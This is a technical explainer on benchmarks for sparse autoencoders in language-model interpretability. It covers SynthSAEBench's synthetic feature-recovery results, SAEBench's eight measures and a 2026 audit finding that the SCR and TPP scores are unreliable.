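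Suppose "animal" is present 100 times, 20 of them with "dog". Latent A is active on the 20 dogs, and latent B is active on the 80 other animals. B has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 score is 0.89. A is also scored against "animal", because its direction is closest to that feature. Its precision is 1 but its recall is only 0.2, so its F1 score is 0.33. If a third latent, C, has a precision and recall of 0.9, the SAE's average F1 score over the three latents is 0.71. This is an example of feature absorption, which both measures penalise.

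### What the designs scored

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with five random seeds each. The *SynthSAEBench* documentation lists the averages. These are for an L0 of 25, which is about the number of the 4,096 most common features that are active at once:

| Design | F1 | MCC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
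| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| ReLU | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Variance explained measures reconstruction, with 1 as perfect. The standard deviations across seeds are all below 0.005, so the benchmark can detect differences that would be too small to distinguish from noise in most tests on language models.

The Matryoshka SAE recovers features best, but it reconstructs activations worse than every design except the ReLU SAE. Its lead in feature recovery depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK and JumpReLU both rise to an F1 score of 0.82, against 0.86 for Matryoshka, and BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC (0.753 against 0.746). If each design uses the better of the two L0 values, Matryoshka still leads by about 0.06 on F1 and 0.04 on MCC. This comparison seems fairer because users can choose their own L0, and it gives Matryoshka a much smaller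 lead than in the table.

Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, has the best reconstruction and the worst F1 score. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same. With fewer dimensions, the features' directions overlap more. The other designs then reconstructed the activations less well, but Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better, even as its F1 score and MCC fell. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations without learning the features behind them. In a language model the true features aren't known, so a researcher would have seen the better reconstruction but not the lower F1 score and MCC.

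No SAE design comes close to a perfect score. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reach an F1 score of 0.974, so the activations contain the information needed to detect the features. The right ceiling for MCC is less clear. In a later audit that used the benchmark to check other metrics, Chanin built an artificial SAE from the 4,096 most common features and their exact strengths, which by construction scores 1 on both measures. But when he trained only the decoder of an SAE and supplied the true strengths, its MCC was about 0.87. An SAE with too few latents for all the features can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing the missing features into the latents it has. An MCC above 0.87 may therefore require a different training objective, which would put Matryoshka's 0.79 closer to the practical limit than a ceiling of 1 suggests.

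### Does failure here predict failure on real models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a best case for SAEs, because its activations really are sums of feature directions. According to the documentation, if a design can't recover the features even then, "there's little reason to expect it to work on a real model".

If SAEs miss features even when those features are directions, their disappointing results on language models can't be entirely due to the models not really storing concepts as directions, as people often suggest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and locate the bottleneck in the SAE designs and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis". Their experiment shows that the designs are a problem, but it leaves open whether the hypothesis is also a problem.

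As a filter for new designs, the argument has a gap, because it needs the artificial activations to be easier than real ones in every respect that matters. Interference is one respect in which they may be harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso derive an approximation for the overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour, when $N$ features have random directions in $D$ dimensions:

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{D}}$$

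The overlap depends strongly on the number of dimensions and only slightly on the number of features, which enters through a logarithm. SynthSAEBench's more exact calculation puts the overlap below 0.1 even for ten trillion features in a model with 6,000 dimensions. The benchmark uses 0.15, roughly the overlap of a billion features in 2,000 dimensions, which is about the size of Gemma-2-2B. So a design that fails on SynthSAEBench because of interference could still work on a much larger model. The benchmark's feature directions are also unrelated to each other, whereas in a real model those for "poodle" and "husky" might well be similar. A design that used such similarities would get no benefit from them here.

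Whether an SAE fails this benchmark also depends on the settings. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran four designs on it and got a very different ranking. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test, recovered features best, with an average similarity of 0.64 at an L0 of 20 and 0.83 at 100. Matryoshka, which did best in the original run, came last, with 0.31 and 0.38. Their measure matches each feature to the most similar latent, without requiring one-to-one matches. The SAEs probably differed too. An SAE with 4,096 latents couldn't average 0.83 over all 16,384 features, so either theirs were much wider than recommended or the average covered fewer features.

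The filter still has some use. The original ranking held up when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the trees. If a design scores badly across many such variants, at its own best L0, that is serious evidence against it, and stronger evidence than a bad score on the standard version alone.

### Why success need not carry over

A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. It shows only that a design can recover features that are single directions, and some concepts may not be. The days of the week, for instance, might lie around a circle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list this among the limitations, and say they don't know the right number of features, strength of correlation or amount of hierarchy for a real model. They also warn of "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to include.

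Some evidence suggests that the results carry over. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the older proxy metrics but separated features much better, and that this advantage grew with SAE size. SynthSAEBench found a similar pattern. But the SAEBench result was public before Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their generator, and they put two-thirds of its features into trees, which the Matryoshka design is meant to handle. In the separate synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, where features are independent, Matryoshka did no better than BatchTopK or JumpReLU. Agreement on a result that nobody knew in advance would be much better evidence.

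The closest thing to such a test has gone badly so far. Chanin had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run experiments in a loop to raise the benchmark's scores. The best F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the linear probes. The MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One of the main changes came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding. The encoder makes a first estimate of the active latents, computes what that estimate leaves unexplained, and uses the result to correct the estimate once. In a comment on Chanin's post, another researcher reported reaching 0.989 with a different refinement, which drops active latents that add little to the reconstruction. That is higher than the probes' 0.974, which was supposed to be the ceiling. Both methods can use the other active latents to rule out a false positive, whereas a probe detects each feature separately.

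Chanin writes that on language models, the corrected encoder "seems to break" at the setting that worked best on the synthetic data. He couldn't tell the effect of a weaker correction from the noise in SAEBench. He suspects that Claude fitted the design too closely to one synthetic model, and plans to build a set of synthetic models with different properties. The gain of 0.09 in F1 on SynthSAEBench has not yet produced a clear gain anywhere else, though the noise makes it hard to say how much of the improvement is lost on real models.

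## SAEBench: eight measures and no single score

SAEBench is a suite of tests for SAEs on real language models. Chanin used it to try to confirm the gains Claude had made on synthetic activations, without a clear result. Chanin, one of its 15 authors, calls it the field's de facto standard. Karvonen and colleagues released a beta version in December 2024 and a revised one in March 2025, then presented the paper that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

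They built it because most papers on new SAE designs relied on one kind of evidence, better reconstruction at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. Their suite has eight measures, grouped under four things that a good SAE should do:

| Capability | Measure | What the test does | Minutes per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | L0 and loss recovered | Replaces activations with reconstructions | 9 |
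| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Predicts activations from descriptions | 9 |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Classifies texts with one or a few latents | 3 |
| Concept detection | Absorption | Looks for gaps in first-letter latents | 26 |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Changes one fact and checks the others | 45 |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Suppresses knowledge of dangerous biology | 10 |
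| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes an unwanted cue from a classifier | 6 |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Damages one classifier and checks the others | 2 |

Disentanglement means that separate concepts have separate latents. The times are for an SAE with 16,000 latents on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and total just under two hours. The first run also needs about two and a half hours of preparation. *SAE Bench*, the software's documentation, now also lists a ninth evaluation, a version of sparse probing that Karvonen and colleagues added after the paper.

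SAEBench includes more than 200 trained SAEs as baselines for new designs. They cover seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, gated and P-anneal. In the P-anneal SAE, the penalty shifts during training from the sum of the activations towards a count of the active latents. Each design was trained at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Half are for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and half are for a middle layer of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model.

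Someone with a new idea can train matching SAEs and compare them with the published scores. In a comment on the beta's announcement, Karvonen said that training six SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B costs about $1. Chanin's figure for properly testing one design change is more than $1,000, which presumably allows for wider SAEs, longer training and repeated runs.

### Finding labelled concepts

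Sparse probing measures whether a single latent, or a handful, can do the work of a trained classifier. The suite has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, whether a product review is positive, or which programming language a file is in. For each task, the procedure is:

1. Run 4,000 labelled texts through the language model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over each text.
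2. Pick the k latents whose averages differ most between the positive and negative texts.
3. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those k numbers alone.
4. Report its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

Karvonen and colleagues used k = 1, 2 and 5, and focused on k = 1 because a person would most like to find one latent per concept. As a baseline, they ran the same test on single coordinates of the activation vector, which scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin tested the widely used SAE with 65,000 latents on the same layer and measured 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five.

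Some of the SAE's advantage over the baseline could come from picking the best of 65,000 latents instead of the best of 2,304 coordinates. But more latents don't guarantee a better score, because the 16,000-latent SAE from the same series scored 0.76. The narrow range of scores is a bigger problem for a benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probing did little to separate designs, widths or L0 values, much as Gao and colleagues had found with their 61 tasks.

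The absorption measure starts from the first-letter test of Chanin and colleagues, who used ablation to confirm that a latent for "short" had taken over part of the "starts with S" feature. The ablation check stops working in later layers, because the model has already copied the spelling information to another token's position. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure each latent's contribution to the activation instead of its effect on the output.

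They first train a probe for each letter on the model's activations, which gives a direction $p$ for "starts with S". Sparse probing then finds the SAE's main latent for the letter. A second latent counts as a main latent too if adding it raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. This way, an SAE doesn't lose points for having one latent for capital "L" and one for lowercase "l". For each token that the probe classifies correctly, they compute

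$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}, \qquad M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. $M$ is how much of the letter direction the main latents supply, and $A$ is how much other latents supply. If $M$ is at least as large as the amount in the model's own activation, the main latents have done their job and the score for that token is zero.

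Suppose that for the token "short", the main latent supplies 3 units of "starts with S", the "short" latent supplies 5 and another latent supplies 1. The absorption score is then (5 + 1)/(5 + 1 + 3), or 0.67. SAEBench averages these scores over the test tokens and reports one minus the average, so that higher is better.

This version detects partial absorption, where the main latent is active but too weak, and cases where several latents share the missing part. It may also count things that aren't absorption. In the beta, a latent counted as absorbing only if its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's and it supplied at least 40% of the letter information. The published settings drop both conditions, so an unrelated latent that happens to overlap slightly with "starts with S" adds to $A$.

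### Changing a fact and erasing a subject

Probing and absorption concern what latents detect, while RAVEL tests whether someone can use latents to change the model's output. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed it to compare interpretability methods in general, including SAEs. It tests whether a method can change one attribute of a thing without changing its other attributes.

For example, a model may complete "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". In SAEBench's version, the SAE encodes the model's activations for "Paris" and for "Tokyo". A learned mask selects some of the latents, and their values for Tokyo replace their values for Paris. The SAE decodes the result, which replaces the original Paris activation in the model. If the selected latents carry only the country, the model should now complete the first prompt with "Japan" but still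 complete the second with "French".

The score for an attribute is the average of two rates:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

Cause is how often the target attribute changes to the new value, and Isolation is how often the other attributes stay the same. SAEBench runs the test on cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender), using the 500 names and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. It trains the mask on 7,000 examples, half for changing the target attribute and half for preserving the others, and computes the score on another 3,000.

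An edit that changed nothing would have a Cause of 0 and an Isolation of 1, for a score of 0.5. A supervised method that learns its own directions reached 0.87. Chanin's figure for the SAE with 65,000 latents is 0.71, a little over halfway between the two. A perfect score may be impossible for any SAE because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a model may not store two attributes separately. Country and continent are a likely example, since the edited model would have to give Japan as the country Paris is in and still give Europe as its continent.

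Of the eight measures, unlearning is the closest to a safety application. The aim is to make the model fail multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, from the WMDP-bio test set, without making it worse at anything else. SAEBench discards latents that are active too often on Wikipedia articles, keeps the 10 or 20 of the rest that are most often active on biology texts, and sets them to a large negative value whenever they activate.

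The SAE's score comes from whichever of 16 combinations of settings lowers biology accuracy the most while keeping accuracy above 99% on unrelated questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing. Both accuracies cover only questions that the unmodified model gets right however the options are ordered. Picking the best combination on the test questions makes every SAE look somewhat better than it is, though this should matter less when comparing SAEs. A more serious problem is that the measure depends on a single subject, because Gemma-2-2B was accurate enough for only one of the existing unlearning tests. Scores also vary greatly by layer, and SAEs on the deepest layers that Karvonen and colleagues tested scored close to zero at every width.

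### Taking gender out of a profession classifier

In RAVEL and unlearning, changing a few important latents may be enough to alter the model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a stricter test that requires the chosen latents to contain the whole concept, so SCR and TPP set those latents to zero. Any part of the concept that lies elsewhere in the SAE remains after the ablation and lowers the score.

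SCR automates an experiment by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using professional biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do equally well by detecting gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time and matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, which showed that it had mostly learned gender.

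To repair the classifier, they found 67 latents that influenced its answers, across SAEs at many places in Pythia-70M, a very small model. They read the texts that activated each latent and judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession. Many of these had to do with gender. Setting those 55 to zero raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered accuracy on gender to 54.0%, close to chance. A classifier trained on the balanced set, which lacked the misleading cue, reached 93.0% on profession.

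SCR's formula expresses this as the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieved:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}} = \frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} \approx 0.86$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on profession, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of the classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means the ablation didn't help, 1 means it removed the bias completely, and a negative score means it made the classifier worse.

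A benchmark can't have a person read dozens of latents for every SAE. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the reader with a second probe, trained to detect gender. Each latent gets an attribution score,

$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

where $d$ is the latent's direction, $P$ is the gender probe's direction, and the bracket is the difference between the latent's average activation on one gender's biographies and on the other's. A latent scores highly if it pushes the probe strongly and is much more active for one gender. SCR ablates the latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, and SAEBench's main results use the top 20. The suite has eight such tasks. Four use pairs of professions, with gender as the misleading cue, and four use pairs of product categories,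 with the reviewer's opinion as the cue.

The replacement makes the test fast, but it changes what the test measures. In the original experiment, a person who had never seen labels for gender could find the problem by reading latents. SCR uses the labels to select latents, so the latents don't have to be interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues checked how much this matters by having a language model reject latents that didn't look relevant. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, but the filter was only moderately reliable. Its agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

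The results from Marks and colleagues partly support the shortcut. When they chose 55 latents using gender labels instead of their own judgement, accuracy on profession was the same, at 88.5%. But accuracy on the lowest-scoring group (for example, male nurses) was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% when people chose the latents. SCR uses only overall accuracy, so the two methods would have scored the same.

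Scores in SAEBench are much lower than 0.86. Chanin ablated 20 latents and measured 0.26 for the SAE with 65,000 latents and 0.36 for the one with 16,000. Some drop is expected because Marks and colleagues ablated more latents, from many SAEs, in a far smaller model.

SCR needs datasets with two overlapping labels, which are scarce. TPP applies the same idea to any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. For example, one dataset has biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, with a separate probe for each profession. SAEBench ablates the latents that matter most to the dentist probe, then checks how much accuracy each of the five probes loses. It repeats this for every profession. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of probe $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the ablation of the latents for class $i$. The score is

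$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If ablating the dentist latents costs the dentist probe 20 percentage points and the others 2 points each, that class contributes 0.18. (The formula printed in the paper has the subtractions the other way round, which would give good SAEs negative scores. Chanin's description of the metric matches the version here.)

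TPP scores are small when few latents are ablated. The same two SAEs score between 0.05 and 0.07 when 20 latents are ablated. The 2026 audit found serious faults in both SCR and TPP.

### What the comparison found

The best-known result is that Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. These results were for Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200. The project's web page describes them as "near best" on sparse probing, which would make it four measures. Karvonen and colleagues put the lead over other designs at 30–40% for absorption and SCR. The lead often disappeared at L0 values above 200.

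Matryoshka SAEs did poorly on reconstruction. At an L0 below 100, the order from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the differences nearly vanished, and only P-anneal and ReLU were still behind.

Karvonen and Nanda co-wrote both SAEBench and the four-author Matryoshka paper, and Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs specifically to reduce absorption, so there is some reason to suspect that the benchmark favors Matryoshka SAEs. But absorption, SCR, TPP and sparse probing were all in the December 2024 beta, before Karvonen and colleagues had added any Matryoshka SAEs to the suite. It seems more likely that Bussmann and colleagues targeted known weaknesses, some of which the benchmark measures, than that anyone shaped the benchmark around their design.

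Karvonen and colleagues report that the other recent designs (TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, gated and JumpReLU SAEs), which were mostly meant to improve reconstruction, often did about equally well on the newer measures. The original ReLU SAE was clearly worse on most of these measures, although wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored best of all on probing with a single latent.

One result reversed between versions. In the beta, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues presented this as an example of how the field had done harm by pursuing reconstruction. They then trained ReLU SAEs with a better recipe and found that these had the most absorption of any design. They think the first result came from dead latents, which never activate. The metric wasn't at fault, but for about three months anyone who relied on the beta would have drawn the wrong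 lesson about ReLU SAEs. As with Makelov's results on GPT-2 Small, the differences between designs partly reflected how well each had been trained.

Wider SAEs generally had better reconstruction and automated interpretability scores, but most designs got worse on SCR and absorption as they widened. The published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B show the same pattern up to a million latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause. If "female" splits into dozens of narrow latents, ablating 20 of them leaves much of the concept in place.

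A simpler explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider SAE. To test this, SAEBench repeated the comparison with 5 to 500 ablated latents, and most designs still scored worse as width increased. ReLU SAEs improved, but from the lowest scores in the suite. The wider SAEs may also have needed more training, since every SAE was trained on the same number of tokens.

No L0 was best for everything:

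| L0 | Measures that tend to do best there |
|---|---|
| Low | Automated interpretability |
| Moderate | Sparse probing, SCR |
| High | Reconstruction, RAVEL, TPP, absorption |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They were surprised that RAVEL and TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400, well outside the range most researchers use. They guess that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each latent. That would explain the TPP result, but SCR also ablates latents and measures the effect on probes, so its scores should be best at a high L0 too, and they aren't. At least one of TPP and SCR must therefore depend on something besides how well an SAE separates concepts.

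On Pythia-160M, reconstruction followed the same trends as on Gemma-2-2B, but SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption did not, and the Matryoshka SAE no longer had an advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model, which probably has weaker representations of spelling, professions and demographics. They may well be right, since an SAE can't isolate a concept that the model barely represents. But with only two models, the data are equally consistent with the Matryoshka SAE's lead on SCR being peculiar to Gemma-2-2B. The paper bases its conclusions on Gemma, and most of the headline findings come from a single layer of that model.

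All of these measures compare SAEs with each other. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several tasks, and say they kept those tasks to cover a wider range of abilities. So the SAE that scores best at removing gender from a classifier may still do it worse than a simpler method.

The measures with labelled concepts also test very few of an SAE's latents. With one latent per task, the 35 probing tasks can examine at most 35 of 65,000 latents, or about one in 1,900. The rest could be meaningless without affecting the score. Automated interpretability covers a random sample of all the active latents, but it is one of the measures that differ least between SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues add that none of the eight measures captures the kind of insight researchers get from studying latents by hand.

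### The case against one number

SAEBench doesn't produce a ranking. Its announcement says the results cannot be combined "into a single number without obscuring tradeoffs". The paper gives three reasons: users want different things from an SAE, so any choice of weights would be arbitrary; the measures have different scales; and some measures are much noisier than others.

Chanin's scores for two published SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B show what would go wrong:

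| Measure | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.756 | 0.722 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| Plain average | 0.541 | 0.515 |

The smaller SAE has the higher average, but more than three-quarters of its lead comes from SCR, only because SCR scores differ by more than the others. TPP hardly affects the average because its scores are so close to zero. The gap on TPP is also no bigger than the typical difference between two runs on the same SAE. The average doesn't show that a researcher who needs latents that are easy to describe would prefer the larger SAE, while one who wants to remove a concept would prefer the smaller.

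An organiser could address the problems of scale and noise by rescaling each score between a floor and a ceiling, and by repeating the noisy tests or giving them less weight. The objection about weights is harder to answer. Whether a 0.1 gain in SCR is worth a 0.02 loss in automated interpretability depends on what someone plans to do with the SAE, so more data about SAEs can't settle it.

Karvonen and colleagues are right that a single number would mislead people choosing an SAE for a particular job. But without one, people trying to improve SAEs in general can use SAEBench to tell whether a new design is an improvement only if it is at least as good on every measure. The Matryoshka SAE, the clearest success in the suite, does not meet that condition because its reconstruction is worse. Someone who prefers BatchTopK for its reconstruction and someone who prefers Matryoshka for its separation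 of concepts can both cite SAEBench, which gives them no way to resolve the disagreement.

With eight separate scores, a design can also easily lead on at least one by chance. If seven designs were equally good and the eight measures ranked them independently and at random, any given design would have a probability of $1 - (6/7)^8$, or about 71%, of coming top on at least one measure. A paper that reports only the measure on which its design leads is therefore very weak evidence that the design is better. Under the same assumptions, the chance that any of the seven designs would lead on five or more measures is under 2%. The real chance is higher because the measures overlap, and SCR and TPP in particular share most of their procedure, but luck is still a poor explanation for the Matryoshka result.

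## The 2026 audit of SAEBench

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of SAEBench that tested whether its scores distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures, SCR and TPP, and that most of the others are noisier than the field assumes.

Chanin first wrote down five properties that a good metric ought to have:

- Where an SAE's true quality is known, as on synthetic data, the score rises with it.
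- The score rises as the SAE trains.
- The same SAE gets nearly the same score when someone tests it again with another random seed.
- Differences between SAEs are much larger than the fluctuations in one SAE's score from one point in training to the next.
- The ranking of SAEs doesn't depend on settings that should be interchangeable, such as how many latents to ablate.

No single group of SAEs can show all five, so he ran three tests. He scored one SAE repeatedly to measure noise, scored other SAEs at many points during their training, and compared scores with true quality on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations.

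The audit covers sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing added to SAEBench after the paper came out. Sae-probes has 113 classification tasks, compared with 35 in the original version, and tunes each probe's regularisation (a penalty that keeps the probe from relying on too many latents) by trying several strengths on held-out data. Chanin left out absorption, which diagnoses one particular flaw, and unlearning, which needs a chat model.

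### How large a gap has to be

For the noise test, Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different seeds, on the widely used Gemma-2-2B SAE with 65,000 latents. The SAE never changed, so any spread in its scores is measurement error.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
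| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 20 latents removed | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 20 latents removed | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| RAVEL, Cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

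The last column is the smallest gap that counts as evidence when two SAEs have had one run each. Suppose the two are really equal, and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of σ√2, and 95% of the time it stays within 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, times σ. But σ is unknown, and five runs give only a rough estimate of it, $s$. To allow for this, Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

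$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Suppose a new SAE beats an old one by 0.02. On sparse probing with one latent, the threshold is 0.035, so the gap could easily be noise. On the one-latent version of sae-probes, the threshold is 0.004, so the gap is five times the threshold. For TPP with 20 latents removed, the threshold is larger than the average score, so a single run couldn't reliably distinguish an SAE with an average score from one that scored zero.

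A gap too large to be noise may still not show that one SAE is better. On one-latent sparse probing, the Gemma-2-2B SAE with 16,000 latents beats the one with 65,000 by 0.034, which is too much to be noise with five runs each. Yet on sae-probes both SAEs average 0.763. The smaller SAE's advantage seems to come from the original test's tasks or the way it trains its probes. Repeating that test would not have revealed this, because both stay the same in every run.

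The thresholds are also specific to one SAE. Chanin found a similar overall pattern on three others, including SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B. He says that a metric's standard deviation varies by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, but his tables show more variation for some settings. With 20 latents removed, TPP had a standard deviation of 0.016 on the SAE above and 0.001 on the one for GPT-2 Small. Researchers working on another model should measure the noise there, as he recommends when precision matters.

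The low figure for automated interpretability applies only when the rest of the procedure is fixed. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored latents from two models while changing the text corpus, the sample of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. On detection, the kind of test SAEBench uses, the average for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. But the ten highest-scoring latents under one sample of examples overlapped with the ten highest-scoring under another about as much as chance would predict. This is compatible with Chanin's result, since an average over 1,000 latents can be steady when the individual scores are not, but it makes the score a poor guide to which latents are interpretable.

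### Scores that fall during training

For the training test, Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and saved 28 checkpoints of each one. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with an L0 of 50 or 100. Reconstruction, automated interpretability, RAVEL's overall score and both versions of sparse probing improved for all four SAEs. SCR and TPP often got worse. For the two SAEs with an L0 of 50, the scores changed by these amounts per billion tokens:

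| Latents removed | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, BatchTopK | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| TPP, Matryoshka | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| SCR, BatchTopK | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| SCR, Matryoshka | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.066 |

TPP fell for all four SAEs when Chanin removed 50 or more latents, but rose for all four when he removed ten or fewer. SCR already fell for both BatchTopK SAEs when he removed ten latents, the setting he treats as standard.

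Training length affects the comparison between designs. SAEBench's main SCR results use 20 latents and SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. At the rates in the table, training on another billion tokens would add about 0.07 to the Matryoshka SAE's lead over BatchTopK, almost entirely because the BatchTopK score would fall.

A good metric can fall during training, because the training loss rewards feature absorption, which can make an SAE worse in some respects. But that doesn't easily explain why TPP rises during training with 10 latents removed and falls with 50, since both settings should measure the same thing.

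### Comparing scores with known quality

The synthetic test can distinguish a bad metric from a bad SAE. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven L0 values each. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, so he assumed each would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

He then built imitations of three SAEBench evaluations. A sparse probing task might be to detect feature 1,347, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both active. The combinations represent human concepts that cover more than one feature. Each TPP task used four sibling features from one family tree, and each SCR task used a target and an unwanted cue from different trees. As a control, some probing and TPP tasks used rarer features that the SAEs had no room to learn, so scores on those tasks should have little to do with an SAE's quality.

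The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC, which measures how closely the latents' directions match the true features:

| Evaluation | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (1, 4, 16) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
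| TPP, features the SAEs lack (10, 100, 500) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks quality fairly well, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP did not correlate with quality at its standard setting of ten latents. At every setting, its correlation was higher on features the SAEs couldn't have learned than on those they should have learned. In March 2025, Karvonen and colleagues had already reported that SAEs for a trained model generally scored much higher than SAEs for a randomly initialised one, except on TPP. They suggested that the comparison might be misleading, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

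SCR's correlation with MCC was +0.65 at the standard setting, about as good as sparse probing's, and it stayed positive with 20 latents removed. With 50 removed it was −0.31, and with 500 it was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even at the standard setting, Chanin's perfect SAE, the one built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

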